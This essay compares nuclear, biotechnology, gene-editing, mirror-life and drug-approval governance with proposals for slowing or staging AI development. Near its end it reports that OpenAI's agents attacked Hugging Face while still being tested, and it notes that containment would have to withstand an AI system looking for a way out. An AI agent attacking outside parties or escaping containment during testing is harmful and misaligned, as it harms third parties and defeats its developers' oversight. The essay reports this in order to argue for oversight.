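President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who was popular in Congress and knew little about atomic energy, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. According to Williams (2005), he told the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946 that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead".

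He made three important changes. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council could not veto it. Private companies, rather than the international authority, would do much of the mining and refining. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until the end.

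Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected to the last of these. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two cards, America's ignorance of how far its research had got and of how much uranium it had. Baruch, he said, was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue the game. The original report had a similar problem because it didn't say when America would stop making bombs, but Baruch made it worse.

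Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. The United States could not accept this, and historians believe the Soviet Union did not expect it to. In December, ten of the commission's members voted for the American plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

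### Why no agreement was likely

A better negotiator would probably not have saved the plan. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials only weakly supported control, because they thought the bomb protected Europe from the larger Soviet army and expected to keep their monopoly for years. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

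Zaidi and Dafoe identify a deeper obstacle, which would have remained even if the two governments had trusted each other more. Inspections thorough enough to convince the United States that there was no secret bomb project would also have revealed where the Soviet laboratories and mines were, helping American bombers to destroy them. The Soviet Union had some reason to worry, because between 1945 and 1949 a number of American generals, journalists and academics argued for attacking it before it could build a bomb. Even the philosopher and well-known pacifist Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war.

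An agreement to slow AI development would raise a similar problem. To confirm that a rival isn't training a forbidden model, an inspector might need to see its data centres, its chips and perhaps its code, all of which would be valuable to a competitor or a saboteur. Researchers may find ways to check how a data centre is used without revealing much else. The United States and China began talks in 2026 but have not yet discussed that question.

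The failure in 1946 is weaker evidence against listing activities as safe or dangerous than it first appears. No country ran its power stations under the scheme, so nobody found out whether the authority could have kept the list up to date or caught violators. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that this is a single case, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. They speculate, for example, that things might have gone better if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong.

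The plan also got remarkably far. The only country with atomic bombs officially offered to hand them over to an international body in return for controls far more intrusive than any in the UN Charter. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to the shock of Hiroshima and partly to the recent war, which had made people willing to consider drastic changes. Hassabis's joint project would need a similar willingness, but he wanted it to start before any comparable event.

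### Atoms for Peace

The UN commission dissolved in 1952. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a different approach in a UN speech that became known as "Atoms for Peace". Countries with nuclear technology would share its peaceful uses, with help from an international agency. The United States then signed agreements with dozens of countries, supplied research reactors and trained foreign scientists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. It inspected nuclear facilities but did not own them, and *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a June 2026 forum post that compares the episode with AI, describes the agency as much weaker than the authority planned in 1946.

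Most countries therefore received the peaceful technology first, so their experience is the best nuclear test of whether a safe version can spread without the dangerous one. India is the standard counterexample. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply it with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not include international inspections. Indian scientists, some of whom had trained in America, separated plutonium from the reactor's used fuel using a chemical process the United States had made public. In May 1974 India exploded a device made with that plutonium and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

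India also had a strong motive, since it had lost a border war with China in 1962 and China had tested a bomb two years later. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann looked for a broader pattern in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). He compared more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation, signed by pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000, with the dates on which countries started weapons programmes or acquired a bomb. Countries that had received more civilian help were more likely to start a programme and more likely to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. The pattern held even for help that suppliers thought harmless, such as training scientists.

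A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help, so the agreements may partly reflect existing ambitions. Statistical controls for threats and wealth reduce this problem but can't remove it, because governments hide such ambitions. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) emphasizes a narrower kind of assistance, namely help enriching uranium, separating plutonium or designing a weapon. If he is right, suppliers could share most of the technology fairly safely as long as they held back those few steps, which is close to what the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had in mind.

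Nicholas Miller disagrees more strongly in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. A power programme makes a country better able to build a bomb, but it also attracts attention from foreign intelligence services and makes the country dependent on foreign fuel and equipment, which suppliers can threaten to cut off.

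Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. Many of the agreements Fuhrmann studied covered research and training, which give a country lasting knowledge and require little further supply. India's plutonium, for example, came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and could not take back. Miller studied power stations, which make a country dependent on its suppliers for decades.

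The same distinction exists in AI, where a hosted model is like the power station and a published one is more like the Indian reactor. If developers had spent ten years publishing narrow tools for anyone to download, they would have taught many people useful skills and had very little control over how those people used them.

### What treaties and inspections achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but in 2025 only nine had them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is part of the reason. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections of their nuclear material. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Nearly every country joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North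 Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA then asked countries to accept broader inspections, including of places they had not declared. Earlier, India's test had similarly led the main exporters of nuclear technology to form a group to agree on what they would sell and on what terms.

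We can't know how many countries would have built bombs without the treaty. Many never wanted them, and others relied on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes under pressure from the United States, which could threaten their security as well as their nuclear supplies. But the treaty gave that pressure a legal basis, and inspections made cheating slower and riskier. People were able to improve the system after each failure because the failures were not immediately catastrophic. A loss of control over a very capable AI system might not leave time for a second attempt.

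### Where the comparison holds and fails

In both nuclear technology and AI, useful and dangerous work share much of the same science and equipment, and governments fear what a rival will do with them. These two features caused most of the problems with nuclear technology. Fear of rivals pushed the United States into a race with Germany and later made the Soviet Union refuse inspections. The current rivalry between the United States and China gives no reason to expect such fear to matter less for AI.

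Nuclear material is much easier to control than software. The American uranium bomb needed about ten tonnes of natural uranium and an enormous plant to process it. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. This slowed the Soviet Union, though low-grade ore is so common that the monopoly could not have lasted. A bomb test also produces traces that other countries can detect. RAND compared AI with nuclear technology and three other cases, and one of its main themes is the difference between governing physical and non-physical things.

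Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium because they are scarce, physical and hard to make. Controls on them can affect who trains the largest models. But a government that loses some plutonium has to find only the missing material, whereas a stolen or published model can be copied onto thousands of computers by the next day.

Governments also owned the early nuclear industry, so American officials had no shareholders to persuade when they wanted to offer the bomb to an international authority. The whole American wartime programme cost about $30 billion in 2016 prices. In late 2026, Anthropic alone was taking in money at a rate of roughly that much every six months, before adjusting for inflation. A company can now pay for a project of that size from its sales, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect private firms to keep advancing AI whatever governments do.

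Atomic energy had no mass market in 1946, and its economic value was still uncertain, so the consultants could put enrichment on the dangerous list without taking anything away from the public. A government that did the same with general-purpose AI today would be withdrawing something people use every day.

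## The biotechnology precedent

Szilard could not persuade nuclear physicists to hold back their results in 1939. In 1974 biologists agreed to a harder restriction, stopping some of their own experiments before any accident had happened. Time's *Doomsday* compared the two episodes and found no similar attempt at self-policing between them. Biologists have paused research several times since, sometimes by choice and sometimes because a government stopped paying for it.

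### The moratorium of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object. The standard laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that tumour genes might get into it and spread to people. Berg held off because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

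Two years later other researchers had a much easier method that could combine DNA from almost any two organisms. Scientists who heard about it at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

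The committee admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile research would suffer. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting within months. Many scientists protested. But everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

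### Asilomar and the guidelines

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with about 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists replaced the pause with rules. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the main principle that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk. It described four levels of containment, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. The scientists agreed not to do a few experiments that looked too dangerous for any existing laboratory.

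They also wanted researchers to use bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory, so that safety would not depend entirely on people following procedures. The guidelines that NIH issued in June 1976 required some experiments to use a strain so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive an escape.

Nobody at Asilomar could measure the risks well. According to *Trust in Science*, a 2017 paper, biologists had to find out how dangerous the new organisms were without doing the research they had just called too dangerous. Berg and colleagues proposed starting with strict rules, studying the organisms under containment and revising the rules as evidence came in.

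The evidence turned out to be reassuring, and NIH relaxed its rules in stages (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). In December 1978 it issued a looser version of the guidelines, with a procedure for further changes. In January 1980 it lowered the containment required for some work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but NIH kept them compulsory for institutions that received its funding.

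Asilomar is evidence that caution can cause little delay. The full moratorium lasted about seven months, and the first medicine made with recombinant DNA, human insulin, reached American patients in 1982. Asilomar also shows that people will loosen strict rules when the evidence allows, which is a useful answer to the fear that a temporary restriction on AI would become permanent. It can't show that caution prevents catastrophes, because the danger turned out to be small. NIH also never had to tighten the rules after bad news, so the case doesn't show whether it would have done so.

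### Why biologists kept to it

NIH paid for the great majority of recombinant DNA research, so it could cut off funding to anyone who broke the rules. The field was also small, and its leaders had written the letter. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that the inventors of the easier method, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, signed it too, even though they had the most to gain from continuing the research.

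Very little money was at stake in 1974, because nobody had a product to sell. But in 1976 Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech, and several teams began racing to make insulin in bacteria. In 1977 one of them, at the University of California, San Francisco, used material that NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the results. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a high-security laboratory in England to do work that the American rules made difficult at home. Genentech won the race by building its genes chemically, which the strictest rules did not cover. Johnson reports that most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, but the rules were getting looser every year.

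AI researchers held their own meeting at Asilomar in January 2017 and agreed on 23 principles, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Hassabis signed them. But no funder enforced the principles, and five years later some of the signatories were competing to release chatbots.

AI shares one of the conditions that helped in 1974. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, so an agreement among the leaders would need few signatories. The other conditions are missing. Private investors and customers pay for the work, and a company that waits loses revenue as well as scientific credit. The nearest equivalent to NIH's power over grants is probably a government's power over advanced chips, which every leading developer needs. Conditions were better before 2022, when companies had less to sell, and this is roughly when Hassabis would have wanted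 his joint project to start.

### What Asilomar left out

The organisers limited the meeting to accidents. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), which compares the episode with efforts to make AI safe, notes that they explicitly excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of people. This probably helped the scientists agree in four days, but it also meant they had no plan for anyone who wanted to do harm.

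The public had little part in the decision either, apart from reading the journalists' reports. Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, later described about five years of angry hearings, town meetings and lawsuits after Asilomar (Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Congress considered several bills and passed none, although some states and cities made their own rules. Scientists had restricted themselves partly because they believed in governing their own work, and Fredrickson thought the restrictions had put that freedom at risk. People outside the field heard experts describe a danger and then say they would handle it. AI companies that warn about their own products are in a similar position.

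### The Soviet programme

While Western biologists were discussing accidents, the Soviet Union was preparing to use the new methods for weapons. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and stockpiling of such weapons but provided no inspectors. Soviet leaders then expanded their programme in secret. At about the time Berg's committee was writing its letter, they set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug maker. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

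In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. They learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989.

American officials relied on the convention in the meantime. Johnson records that in June 1982 NIH's advisory committee considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological weapons. It decided against this because the 1972 convention, which the Soviet Union had signed, already covered such work.

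The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, so American restraint probably did not cause the Soviet expansion. But it did not reassure the Soviets. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Rivals may be just as suspicious of a developer or country that slows down in a way nobody can check.

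The United States lost little by keeping its promise, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. So one side's restraint can be sensible even when the other side cheats, as long as the technology it gives up would not decide a conflict. Governments that expect general AI to be decisive will find it much harder to accept the risk that a rival will cheat.

### Three pauses on dangerous pathogens

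In 2011, a Dutch and an American research group altered bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn whether a natural virus could start a pandemic. Critics worried about accidents and about people copying the work, and in January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year.

The US government has since stopped funding twice. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, it paused funding for projects that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a much broader suspension of what his administration calls dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful.

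| Pause | What stopped | What continued | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu researchers, from January 2012 | Experiments on how bird flu spreads between mammals | Publication of the two disputed studies | Work in countries with settled rules, from January 2013; US-funded groups waited longer |
| US funding, October 2014 to December 2017 | 21 projects | Ten of the 21, after NIH made exceptions, and work with other funding | Projects that passed a new case-by-case review |
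| US funding, since May 2025 | 40 projects, about half on tuberculosis | Privately funded work | None of the 40, as of September 2026 |

The figures in the last row come from Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the American policy. They show one drawback of a hurried definition. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause the kind of disaster the order was meant to prevent.

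Definitions can also be too narrow. In 2016 NIH decided that the earlier US pause did not cover coronavirus research it was helping to fund at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, so the work continued. People still dispute whether research there had anything to do with Covid-19.

The United States Government (2026) set out longer-term rules on 20 July 2026. Federal agencies may no longer fund seven kinds of work, including experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or that recreate an extinct one. An independent board reviews borderline proposals, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal money for up to five years. The earlier suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and the review system is running. Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to write the guidance.

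Scientists on both sides of the debate have criticised the policy. According to Huxiu, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks its vague wording could make it too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks its purpose is to frighten researchers away from all work on infectious disease. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said the government should pay for safer laboratories and training instead. Restrictions have also spread to related research. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that in October NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife.

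The rules have two large gaps. They do not ban privately funded experiments, although institutions that take federal money must report them. They also allow purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country or organisation on an American list of concern. A federal grant may therefore pay for designing an agent on a computer even when it could not pay for making it. This exemption for computational research covers the narrow biological AI tools that worried RAND.

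### Editing patients before embryos

Genome editing is a closer match to Hassabis's order, because biologists deliberately allowed a limited use first. When doctors edit cells in a patient's blood or liver, the changes end with that patient. If they edit an embryo that becomes a person, that person can pass the changes on to later generations. Since 2015 most scientists in the field have supported the first use and opposed the second until it is safe and society has agreed to it. In December 2023, American regulators approved the first treatment based on the editing tool CRISPR, for sickle cell disease.

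One scientist broke the norm. In November 2018 He Jiankui, working in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some had tried to talk him out of them, but none went public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. When a Russian biologist proposed something similar in 2019, he did not get official approval. The violation seems to have strengthened the norm, mainly because governments backed it with laws.

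The norm is under more pressure now. In June 2026 scientists reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage, and *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) describes fears about where that could lead. By September a New York company, Origin Genomics, was testing ways to repair disease genes and hoped to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweighed the risks (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). The success of the permitted treatments adds to the demand, because people whom editing has cured can still pass the disease to their children (KSL, *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*).

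This order has been easier to keep than a similar order for AI would be, for two reasons. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have a healthy child by screening embryos, so few people need the riskier technology. The legal line is also clear, because transferring an edited embryo into a womb is a distinct act. By contrast, a coding assistant can become an agent through a series of small updates, and millions of customers want each one.

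### Mirror life

Most molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms, and immune systems that recognise molecules by their shape might not detect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that mirror bacteria could threaten people, animals and plants, and asked others not to create them (CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*). Some of the 38 had once hoped to build mirror organisms.

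Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) suggests it might be possible in 10 to 30 years. That makes restraint easier, since no company sells mirror bacteria and no scientist has to abandon a finished project. The July 2026 policy bars federal funding for creating them. Huxiu reports that no government had yet passed a law against the research and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage.

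The disagreement is partly about where research should stop. Individual mirror molecules could make good medicines. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) explains that they might also help scientists understand how life works. A sensible rule would allow mirror molecules but forbid mirror organisms. But better methods for making large mirror molecules would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror organism, much as AlphaEvolve's work on algorithms made Gemini cheaper to train.

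The timing is the most useful part of the comparison. Scientists warned about mirror life when they thought it was at least a decade away. Hassabis and his colleagues wrongly thought they needed more breakthroughs before machines mastered language. If people wait until a technology is clearly close before agreeing on limits, somebody may already have it and want to sell it.

### Drug approval as staged release

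Drug regulation restricts products rather than research, and it has worked for decades in a competitive industry. Two disasters led to the American system. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that drugs were safe before selling them. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA official, had refused to approve it without better evidence. In 1962 Congress also required companies to prove that drugs worked.

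Each phase of trials now exposes more people to a new drug, and the company needs permission to continue. Monitoring continues after approval because trials miss some harms. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist, David Graham, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Hassabis's point about mass use also applies to drugs, but a regulator can recall a drug and cannot recall open weights.

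This caution makes patients wait longer for new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs, with little improvement in their quality. Other researchers replied that the number had begun to fall before the law and had also fallen in other countries. Regulators may also be too cautious because the victims of a bad drug are easier to identify than the people who died waiting for a good one.

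During the AIDS epidemic, patients protested outside the FDA over how long drug approval took. In 1992 the agency began approving some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, on the condition that companies finished the trials later. This has brought some treatments to patients years sooner. It also let Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, stay on sale until 2023, four years after a large trial had found no benefit. When governments shared the financial risk of Covid-19 vaccines, companies overlapped the stages of development and had a vaccine authorised within a year. Staged release therefore doesn't have to take a decade if each stage produces results quickly.

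An AI law could copy much of this. Developers could test a system on small groups, show the results to an independent body and get permission before expanding. The approach would apply to any system that could do serious harm, whether narrow or general, so it supports gradual release more than it supports building narrow tools first.

But drug companies can wait because a patent stops rivals from copying their drug and the FDA stops rivals from selling an untested one. AI companies lack this protection. Their rivals catch up in months, and a national regulator can keep an unapproved foreign pill out of pharmacies far more easily than it can stop people from downloading a foreign model.

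Trials are also better at finding common side effects than rare misuse. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, doctors can be about 95% confident that fewer than one person in 1,000 will have it. That is often good enough for a medicine. If one AI user in a million wanted to cause a disaster, a trial of 3,000 people would almost certainly include no such person, but a billion users would include about 1,000. Developers would have to pay experts to attack the system, as some already do.

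Finally, an AI system can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, whereas a drug in storage does nothing. Rules for AI would therefore have to cover the market and also the laboratory, as the Asilomar guidelines did. Containment would have to hold against a system that can look for a way out.
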